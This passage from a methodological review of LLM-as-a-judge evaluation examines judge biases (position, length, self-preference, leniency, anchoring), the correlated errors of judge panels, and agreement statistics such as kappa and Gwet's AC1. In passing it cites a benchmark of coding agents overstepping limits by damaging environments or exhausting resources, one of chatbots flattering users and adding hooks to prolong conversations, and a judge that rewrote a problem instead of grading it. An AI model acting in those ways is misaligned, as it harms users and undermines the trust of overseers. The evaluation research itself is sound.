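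It also made the judges much less decisive. They named the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29% of comparisons and answered "Equal" both times for 51% to 67%. Adding "Equal" to the simple overall question without the written analysis increased disagreement in six of eight settings, often because a judge named a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. Most of the remaining disagreement concerned informativeness, where the judge has to weigh which facts matter. Median disagreement was 43% for informativeness, compared with 4% for fluency. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they could show that the judges became more consistent but could not test whether they became more accurate.

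### Length bias

A judge has a *length bias* if it prefers longer answers regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict. Because the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, Norman and colleagues conclude that the bias has fallen substantially since 2023. They tested only one prompt for pairwise comparisons and warn against generalizing from it.

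The warning is justified. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of their summaries, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The correlation with length was about 0.25. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as judges, so newer judges can't explain the contrast. It must come from the task, the prompt or how the researchers measured the effect.

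Neither correlation measures bias directly. A longer summary may contain more of the important facts, in which case a fair judge would often prefer it. A judge biased against long answers could also show zero correlation on a benchmark where the longer answers are better. To isolate the bias, a researcher has to hold the content constant, for example by padding an answer with repetition and checking whether its score rises.

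One remedy is to make the answers equally long. Asking for a word count isn't enough, because only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. Zarei and colleagues had software count the words and return each draft with the size of the error until the length was right. The average gap fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. But repeated revision can change the content, so the judge no longer scores what the model would normally write.

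Another is to adjust for length statistically, the approach of Length-Controlled AlpacaEval. In a simple version, the analyst fits a regression for the chance p that a model wins:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × L

L is the difference in length between the two answers, and b shows how strongly the judge responds to it. Setting L to zero gives the expected win rate at equal length. Suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.5 per 100 words, and the model's answers are 100 words longer than the other model's. The model wins about 65% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 52%. This adjustment is fair if the extra words are padding, but it takes away deserved credit if they contain useful information, and the regression doesn't show which is the case.

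### Do judges prefer their own answers?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. A strong model's answers may deserve high ratings, so a high rating alone isn't evidence of self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" judgment of each answer's quality from the score the judge gave itself. This measure is only as accurate as the gold judgment, which in such studies often comes from other language models.

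Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks that code can check. They turned the tests for programming problems in LiveCodeBench into yes/no criteria and asked 12 judges whether each solution would pass. For the tests that a solution failed, they calculated how often the judge marked it as passing. They divided the rate for the judge's own solutions by the average rate for solutions from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

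The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but slightly below 1 for two of the other judges. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so its ratio was high partly because it rarely passed other models' faulty code. On IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found only two statistically significant.

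A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot than a weak model's. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the solutions by how often all 12 judges marked them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and in the fourth, the easiest, it wrongly passed none of its own tests. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 for the hardest solutions, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias there.

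Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook uncertainty for self-preference. A model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and it will then sometimes vote for its own wrong one by chance. Their test works as follows:

1. Select the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's.
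2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Replace that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, keep the rival's answer, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. The remainder is the estimate of self-preference.

On QuALITY, a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, but it gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more, so its apparent self-preference was not a preference for itself. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance, 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When four earlier studies were reproduced with this comparison, about half of the results lost statistical significance. The method matches answers only by whether they lost to the rival's answer. Some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so the method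 can still overstate or understate self-preference.

The two studies can both be right. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older and smaller models, which are often uncertain, while the largest ratios on LiveCodeBench came from strong models. Those ratios could also have another cause. A model that misread a programming problem when it wrote the solution may misread the problem again as a judge and miss the fault. This would inflate the model's score even if it had no preference for its own answers. Li and colleagues describe the same risk in medicine when the judge and the model under test belong to the same family.

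A judge's preference for its own answers can shift a published score enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than expected from its general strictness, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. The Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. These figures are less certain than the ones for code, because the reference was a majority vote of five other judges.

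Self-preference may come partly from the text itself. Work cited in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) suggests that a judge favours text with low *perplexity*, meaning text it can easily predict, which includes most of what it writes. Labels may also matter. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges rated selections instead of written text, in a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. The label "self" raised scores and the label "other" lowered them, regardless of who had made the selection.

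Removing authors' names from the prompt is an easy precaution, but it can't hide a familiar writing style. Pairwise comparison is riskier than rubric scoring, since Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference with it. It is safer to choose a judge from a model family that isn't under test, as Reese and colleagues did. Even that doesn't guarantee independence, because developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs.

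### Leniency

A lenient judge gives higher marks than a careful human would. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) asked four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts to rate how relevant legal documents were to search queries, on a scale from 0 to 2. Three language models rated the same 812 query-document pairs with two prompts. All three tended to give higher ratings than the auditors, and their average error was between 0.46 and 0.66 points, roughly a quarter to a third of the scale.

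The models' ratings were still useful for comparing search engines. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems by the auditors' ratings and again by each model's. The models' rankings were often nearly identical to the auditors' for measures that give more weight to documents near the top of the results. They were less reliable for precision and recall, which count relevant documents. Similarly, the judges in Zarei and colleagues' study often disagreed about individual summaries but ranked the four summarizers in much the same order.

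A judge that is equally lenient towards two models shrinks the gap between their scores but doesn't change their ranking. If it passes every right answer and one wrong answer in five, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 68% and one with 80% scores 84%. The ranking can change if the judge is more lenient towards one model's mistakes. If it passes every right answer, plus 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 10% of the second's, a first model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 72%, while a second with 66% scores about 69%.

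Stricter instructions can reduce leniency. Li and colleagues mention "ExaminerGPT", a judge in medical education that marked leniently until its prompt was made stricter. But stricter instructions may also make a judge reject good answers, so the evaluator needs human labels to see which errors have changed.

### Anchoring on labels and reference answers

*Anchoring* occurs when a judge leans towards a verdict or value already in its prompt. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied it with software that decides whether records in two databases refer to the same thing, such as a film. The judge saw both records and the software's decision, "match" or "non-match", and rated from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified the decision. The researchers then reversed only the decision. With the more detailed of two prompts, the rating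 changed by more than two points for 53% to 99% of record pairs, depending on the judge and data.

As Ravideshik and Kejriwal acknowledge, that result doesn't demonstrate anchoring, since a good judge should change its rating when a correct decision becomes an incorrect one. The direction of the change is more informative. A judge that follows the evidence should move towards the displayed label in at most about half of the cases, and with this prompt the share was 50% or less in 12 of 15 conditions. The clearest sign of anchoring appeared with a shorter prompt and two databases with nearly identical names, when all three judges moved towards the label in 70% to 80% of cases.

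When the label was visible, the model's ratings often failed to separate correct decisions from incorrect ones. Hiding the label and asking the model to decide for itself gave much better results on some data, and for one system the model separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly. The model's task also differed between the two prompts, so the visible label may not be the only reason for the difference. Hiding the label did not help in some cases where the names were nearly identical.

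A reference answer is supposed to influence the judge's verdict, but it can lead to a wrong verdict if it is incorrect or is only one of several acceptable answers. An evaluator can test for this by replacing some references with deliberately wrong ones and giving the judge answers known to be correct. If the judge starts marking those answers wrong, it is comparing them with the reference instead of checking facts, which is acceptable only if the references are reliable.

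People also anchor on scores they are shown. For JurisTCU, an earlier set of Brazilian court documents, a legal expert reviewed a language model's relevance scores and agreed with all of them. Fernandes and colleagues report that JurisTCU's makers saw a risk of confirmation bias in this procedure. Human labels for checking a judge should therefore come from people who haven't seen its verdicts.

### Different verdicts on the same answer

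A judge can also change its verdict when given the same prompt again. Norman and colleagues had 16 judges repeat the same judgments three to five times at temperature zero. The judges' average reliability, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark. Earlier studies cited in the paper found the same verdict in more than 95% of repeats at temperature zero, but in as few as 70% at temperature 1. Temperature zero doesn't remove all the variation, especially in models that reason before they answer.

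This variation adds to the within-item variance of a score. Repeating each judgment with caching turned off and taking the majority verdict reduces it.

Repeating a judge's evaluations does not reduce its bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of 16 judges, 0.992, but the strongest position bias of the 21 judges in the wider study. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, so a report that gives only a judge's consistency can make a poor judge look trustworthy.

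### Questions the judge can't answer

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, but a judge that doesn't understand the subject has to rely on how the answer looks. Two benchmarks in Norman and colleagues' study show how much this matters. MT-Bench records which answer human experts preferred. JudgeBench has 350 items, many in mathematics and coding, each with one objectively correct answer. The table gives the share of items, excluding ties, on which the judge picked the preferred or correct answer.

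| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

The six judges perform similarly on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench two of them are nearly always right and two do only moderately better than chance. Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, so those models might do better in normal use. Some judges show more position bias on harder items. Swapping the order of the answers changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench.

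Even a strong judge can fail on unfamiliar material. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether medical concepts were valid. Its agreement with human annotators was good on the original concepts (kappa 0.78) but fell to 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. Kappa also depends on the mix of valid and invalid items, so a change in that mix could explain part of the drop. Still, checking the judge only on the original concepts would have missed its low agreement on the altered ones.

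Ravideshik and Kejriwal found a related weakness when they replaced the names in pairs of matching medical records with anonymous names. In six of nine conditions, the judge's rating fell by more than two points for 61% to 69% of the pairs. The same change hardly affected ratings for records from general-knowledge databases. The judges apparently relied on recognising the medical names instead of comparing the other evidence.

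The prompt can supply knowledge the judge lacks, either as a reference answer or as retrieved documents such as clinical guidelines. Retrieved documents help only if the judge can understand them, and only 6 of the 134 healthcare studies gave their judges retrieved evidence. Li and colleagues also describe a judge based on GPT-4o that altered a matching problem and then "solved" the altered version instead of evaluating the original answer.

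### Panels of judges

Because individual judges have different biases, some evaluators use a panel and take the majority vote. This works well if the judges make their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026) tested whether judges do this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

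Kohli calculated the panel's number of independent votes with the formula for the effective sample size of clustered questions, substituting judges for questions. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The first five judges provide about 2.0.

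All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong about 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent judges. Kohli's simulation accounted for some items being harder than others, which explained only about 7% of the gap. Methods that give more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of it.

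The best single judge reached 71.8% on this dataset, about the same as the panel, and did better than the panel on two others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). Reese and colleagues found a similar result with three judges. The best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus and the panel had 0.74, a difference too small to matter on 448 judgments.

Comparing a panel with its best member is a severe test, because an evaluator without human labels doesn't know which member is best. The nine judges in Kohli's first dataset averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Kohli also chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But a test on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, again gave only about two effective votes.

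Panels are more useful against biases specific to one judge. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of five judges from different families showed less self-preference on IFEval than its members did individually and was at least as accurate, though some self-preference remained. A panel can't correct a mistake that most of its members make, such as a shared preference for fluent text, so adding judges is no substitute for human labels. Evaluators could also use those labels to identify the best judge, which may make the rest of the panel unnecessary.

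## Measuring agreement between judges and humans

To check an LLM judge, an evaluator has people mark a sample of the outputs it judged and compares the two sets of verdicts. Reports usually give the result as one number, such as 86% agreement or a kappa of 0.71. Agreement of 86% can describe a useful judge or a nearly useless one, depending on what share of the outputs were good.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

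*Percent agreement* is the share of outputs on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It is 86% in both of the constructed samples below, which contain 100 answers each.

| | Balanced sample | Mostly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 43 | 83 |
| Both fail | 43 | 3 |
| Judge passes, human fails | 7 | 7 |
| Judge fails, human passes | 7 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
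| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |

In the second sample, a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the human 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the human kept their pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. In the balanced sample both pass half the answers, so P_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and κ = 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. In the other sample both pass 90%, so P_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and κ = 0.04/0.18 = 0.22. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

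Percent agreement shows how often a person would overturn the judge's verdicts, which is 14 times in 100 in both samples. Kappa shows how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. The judge in the second sample does this poorly, catching only 3 of the 10 answers that the human marked as failing. Li and colleagues describe a large gap between the two measures in a healthcare study, with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

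### Why the four counts should be published

Kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.22 partly because the second sample had a higher share of good answers. A judge that was wrong on 14% of good answers and 14% of bad ones, as in the balanced sample, would have a kappa of only 0.48 if 90 of the 100 answers were good. The rest of the fall occurred because the judge missed 7 of 10 failures in the second sample, compared with 7 of 50 in the first. Kappa alone doesn't separate these two causes, so kappas from benchmarks with very different pass rates aren't comparable.

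Researchers who get a low kappa on a sample where one label is much more common than the other often attribute it entirely to that imbalance, citing a "paradox" that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark that measures how coding agents overstep their limits, compared Gemini 3 Flash's labels with those of human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for violations involving file reads, but −0.01 for damage to the system environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations.

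A kappa near zero can fairly describe a judge's performance even when the judge and people agree on most runs. Suppose people find two violations in 100 runs and the judge flags two different runs. The judge and the people agree on 96% of the runs, but the judge has found none of the violations, and kappa is −0.02. With only two violations in the sample, though, the evaluator has learned little about how the judge would do on the next twenty violations.

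Some researchers use measures that are less sensitive to the mix. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports percent agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided. For two verdicts, PABAK is 2P_o − 1. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two pass rates. The table below applies these measures to the two samples and to a judge that passes everything in the second sample.

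| Measure | Balanced sample | Mostly passes | Judge passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 86% | 61% | 50% |

AC1 and PABAK are highest for the judge that always returns the more common verdict. They remain stable when one verdict is much more common than the other because they give little weight to the rare verdict, which is usually the one that matters in a safety test.

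The last row is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of good answers the judge accepts) and specificity (the share of bad answers it rejects). *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for using it instead of kappa to choose a judge, because kappa measures consistency between two raters and the evaluator wants accuracy against the truth. This is sensible when the human labels are accurate enough to be treated as the truth. Balanced accuracy also stays the same when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

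A *confusion matrix* is the table of the four counts. A reader can compute every measure above from it, but can't recover the counts from any one of those measures. It also shows the direction of the errors. In both samples the seven wrong passes and seven wrong failures cancel out, so the judge's pass rate equals the human's. If all 14 errors were wrong passes, agreement would still be 86%, but the judge would overstate the score by 14 points. An evaluator also needs these counts to correct a score for judge error.

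### Grades, several raters and rankings

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is wrong for grades. A judge that gives 4 where a person gives 5 has come closer than one that gives 1. *Weighted kappa* allows for the distance. With the common quadratic weights it is

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap between the two grades) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa counts a miss of one level on a five-level scale one sixteenth as much as a miss of four. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for its benchmark SciLaws-Bench, where a judge grades on five levels how much of a hidden equation a model has recovered. The judge and human experts gave the same grade on only 66.7% of 135 answers, but they were within one level on 98.5%, and the weighted kappa was 0.84.

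Weighting kappa doesn't fix the problem of a lopsided sample. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court rulings, two sets of grades for the form of the summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. The weighted kappa was still −0.11, because nearly all the grades were the same. For another measure in the study, whose counts were spread across the range, weighted kappa was 0.91 or 0.85, depending on the weights.

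*Krippendorff's alpha* suits studies with more than two raters or with missing labels, such as when each person labels a different part of the sample. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the analyst chooses a measure of disagreement suited to categories, grades or numbers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses alpha to compare several LLM judges. It also reports kappa for each pair and the raw agreement, because alpha also drops when almost every verdict is "no". A high alpha among judges doesn't show that any of them agrees with people.

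An evaluator who wants to rank systems can compare the rankings from judges and humans directly. *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the study of Brazilian court documents, Fernandes and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.32 to 0.53 between the language models and the auditors. Yet on two measures, the models' and auditors' rankings of the 15 search systems often had a tau above 0.90, which means that they ordered at most five of the 105 pairs differently. The bootstrap intervals for tau sometimes extended below 0.90, so the match is less certain than the point estimates suggest.

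Correlation between judge and human scores is a poor substitute for agreement when the absolute scores matter. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point higher than the human graders do has a perfect correlation with their scores but never gives the same score.

### The trouble with "substantial agreement"

Many papers describe kappa values in words. Reese and colleagues print the usual scale, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *AdversaBench* (2026), a system for finding prompts that make models fail, calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate". A kappa of 0.71 is therefore "substantial" in one paper and "moderate" in the other. Reese and colleagues also describe their own raters' agreement as "almost perfect" in one place and "substantial" in another, where they give the kappa as 0.80, the boundary between the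 two categories.

A consistent scale wouldn't help much, because its labels wouldn't account for the mix of good and bad answers or how serious a mistake would be. The judge that is right on 86% of good answers and 86% of bad ones would have "substantial" agreement with humans on the balanced sample but "moderate" agreement on the sample with 90% passes. An overall label can also hide large differences between criteria. The panel of three judges that Reese and colleagues tested on replies to users with psychosis had a "substantial" overall kappa of 0.74. Its kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the user's delusion. A developer would have little reason to trust the panel to catch embellished delusions.

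### Comparison with human-human agreement

A more useful baseline is the agreement between two people on the same items. If trained annotators reach a kappa of only 0.6 with each other, nobody should expect an LLM judge to reach 0.9 with them.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. The benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether each reply breaks a given rule. Six annotators worked in pairs, each pair labelling a different set of 30 replies, and the judge labelled all 90.

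| Annotators | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between the judge and each person |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0.70 | 0.77 and 0.43 |
| A3 and A4 | 0.93 | 0.86 and 0.80 |
| A5 and A6 | 0.63 | 0.71 and 0.63 |
| All | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Huang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. The pooled figures support this, but the results for individual pairs differ widely. The judge did worse than the people in the second group and at least as well as those in the third.

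A second study with 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, was less favourable. The judge's kappa with people was 0.65, compared with 0.73 between people. It also revealed differences between rules that the pooled figures had hidden:

| Rule against | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 90.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Hooks to prolong the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% | 57.5% |
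| Artificially human speech | 75.0% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 71.7% |

People agreed with each other about flattery in 18 of 20 replies, so a vague rule doesn't explain the judge's difficulty with it. On human-sounding speech, the judge agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. Twenty replies per rule is a small sample, but the gap between judge and people on flattery appeared with all three judges tested.

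GPT-5.4 agreed less with people, but it ranked the benchmark's 26 models almost exactly as Claude Opus 4.6 did (a rank correlation of at least 0.96). The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which of these judges an evaluator picks. People might still rank the models differently, since the judges could share a bias.

The validation of SciLaws-Bench was unusually thorough. Five researchers with scientific training labelled 135 answers for each of three judging tasks, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. SciLaws-Bench compares the judge's verdicts with the majority label, or with the median if there was no majority.

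| Task | Judge and combined expert label | Pairs of experts: average kappa (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formula match a published one? | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.88) |
| Does it meet the scientific criteria? | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) |
| How much of the hidden equation is there? (weighted) | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) |

Huang, Liu and colleagues stress that every judge falls within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. This is a lenient test, because the pair that agreed least sets the bottom of the range, and adding more experts can only widen it. On the scientific criteria, the judge only just reaches the level of that pair.

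The comparison is also uneven because a majority of five people makes fewer mistakes than any one of them, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose five experts are each right on 90% of a balanced set of pass/fail items and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them would have a kappa of 0.64, but a judge with the same accuracy would have a kappa of 0.79 with their majority. A judge that is right only 83% of the time would reach 0.64 and appear to match the experts, although it makes about 70% more mistakes than each of them. Comparing the judge with individual experts avoids this problem. For SciLaws-Bench, the judge-expert kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, close to the range between experts, so the judges still look good.

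A judge can look even better when it only has to agree with at least one expert. Li and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%. When experts disagree on a pass/fail question, any verdict agrees with at least one of them.

### Can the judge replace the annotators?

Agreement figures don't establish several of the assumptions needed to conclude that a judge can replace people without losing quality, while saving a great deal of money. Evaluators often draw this conclusion from these comparisons, reasoning that people's labels are the accepted standard and that the judge disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other.

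Two people and a judge can agree perfectly even if they all miss the same subtle error in one answer out of ten. A judge that favours fluent text may share that bias with hurried annotators. The human raters may also lack the relevant expertise. The two raters in the psychosis study had guidance from clinicians but, as Reese and colleagues note, no clinical training.

A judge can also agree with the correct labels as often as people do and still be more biased. Suppose people wrongly pass 5% of answers and wrongly fail another 5%, more or less at random, while a judge wrongly passes 10% and wrongly fails none. Both are wrong on 10% of answers, but the pass rate from the human labels is about right and the judge's is ten percentage points too high. Using several annotators partly cancels out their individual biases, whereas a single judge that replaces them all applies the same bias to every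 item.

An agreement baseline from a few annotators depends heavily on who they are. In the EUDAIMONIA study, a judge's kappa of 0.71 would be well above that of one pair of annotators and well below that of another. Careless annotators agree less with each other, which makes the baseline easier for a judge to meet. An evaluator who saves money on human labels can therefore make the judge look like a better replacement for human annotators.

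The validation sample may not resemble the outputs that the judge will score. Huang, Liu and colleagues chose equal numbers of answers from nine models and spread them across the judge's grades. This tests borderline cases well and keeps kappa from dropping sharply, but they point out that the results describe this sample and not average agreement on the benchmark. In the psychosis study, all 64 replies answered 16 messages, and every message came from a simulated user with psychosis, so the study provides no evidence on how the judge scores replies to other users.

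Many papers report kappa without an interval. The usual large-sample formula gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.86 for the kappa of 0.72 in the balanced sample of 100 answers. For the kappa of 0.22 in the other sample, it gives −0.06 to 0.50, so the judge could be no better than chance. An evaluator can also get an interval by bootstrapping the items, or whole groups of items if they are related. EUDAIMONIA reports a human-human kappa of 0.76 on 90 replies, which has an interval of very roughly 0.6 to 0.9. In a sample of this size, a judge whose true kappa is well below the human one could easily come within 0.05 of it, so finding no clear difference is weak evidence that the judge is as good.

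A judge may still be able to replace people, but the evaluator has to decide how much worse than people the judge is allowed to be, and then collect enough labels to rule out a larger gap.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this decision into a statistical procedure. It needs several people who have labelled the same items:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, check whether the model's label or that annotator's label is closer to the labels of the remaining people. Ties count for both.
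2. Compute the share of items on which the annotator was at least as close, and the same share for the model. Subtract the model's share from the annotator's.
3. Test whether this difference is smaller than a margin ε, which the evaluator sets in advance. The margin is the loss of quality that the evaluator will accept because the model is cheaper. With fewer than 30 items, use a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution, such as Wilcoxon's signed-rank test.
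4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins the test against at least half of them.

The choice of the margin ε can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the annotator is closer to the others 16 times, the model is closer 12 times, and they tie 72 times. Counting ties for both, the shares are 88% and 84%, a difference of 4 points with a standard error of about 5.3. With a margin of 10 points, the p-value is about 0.13 and the model doesn't win. With a margin of 20 points, it is below 0.01 and the model wins. A report that a judge "passed" is therefore hard to interpret without the margin, and passing with a large margin doesn't mean that the judge matches people.

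The procedure improves on comparing two kappas by eye, since it treats the judge and each annotator alike and allows for chance. Its main practical difficulty is needing a panel of people who have all labelled the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It tests whether the members of a panel that mixes people and the model agree with each other nearly as much as the members of a panel of people alone. About 100 labelled items are often enough.

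Both tests use human labels as the standard, so neither can detect errors that the model shares with the people who labeled the items. *AltRA-Test* advises reporting how much the people agree with each other alongside the test result, because a model can pass even when they hardly agree and their labels contain little information. The evaluator still needs another check on the labels, such as a few items with known answers.

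### Questions on which reasonable people differ

Two careful people can disagree about whether a comment is toxic without either making an error, and more training won't necessarily make them agree. The usual practice is to take the majority label, so a comment is labeled "toxic" whether the vote was 51-49 or unanimous. A judge that gives the minority label is marked wrong even when the vote was 51-49.

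A majority label can also make a judge look better than people. Suppose every item in a sample splits people 60-40. Two people chosen at random will agree on 52% of items (0.6² + 0.4²), but a judge that always gives the majority answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. The judge scores above the human baseline because it never gives the answer that 40% of people would choose. According to *AltRA-Test*, passing the test shows that a model preserves what annotators have in common. Evaluators who want to represent different groups should use a version of the test that examines each group.

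Rating instructions can create further disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes a *forced choice*, where a rater must pick one option, from a *response set*, where the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. Under a forced choice, a person who would accept two options must pick one, and a judge that would accept the same two may pick the other.

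The paper illustrates the effect with 200 online comments, chosen in equal numbers from those that 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of raters had called toxic. It varies β, the share of "no or unsure" raters who would have counted the comment as toxic in a response set. If 40% of raters called a comment toxic and β is 0.2, the share rises to 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%, and the majority label changes to toxic. The paper assumes the values of β, so the example shows how easily majority labels can change but not how often they are wrong. An evaluator can estimate β by asking for response sets on part of the sample.

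Ambiguous questions lower human agreement even when the task looks objective. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had two people mark a small model's answers to trivia questions. The kappa between the two markers was 0.88 on ordinary questions and 0.75 on a set chosen for its ambiguity.

It is better to keep the individual labels and report the judge's agreement separately for items on which people were nearly unanimous and items on which they split. Errors on the nearly unanimous items are hard to excuse. On the split items, the evaluator can check whether a reasonable share of people gave the same verdict as the judge, or whether the judge's pass rate is close to the human one.

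### Showing annotators the judge's reasons

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) had annotators review their disagreements with a judge that decides whether a chatbot's reply expresses social bias. Three of the authors first labelled 125 replies independently. They then returned only to the replies on which they had disagreed with the judge, saw its label and reasons, and decided whether the label was acceptable.

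| Judge and human majority | Independent labels | After seeing the judge's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 79% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The second column measures agreement in a different sense from the first. The annotators reviewed only disagreements, so the procedure could bring them closer to the judge but could not reveal cases where both had been wrong. They saw one side's argument, which could have anchored their decisions. "Acceptable" is also a lower standard than "the label I would have given". Hida and colleagues say clearly that the second phase is supplementary and that readers shouldn't treat it as independent agreement.

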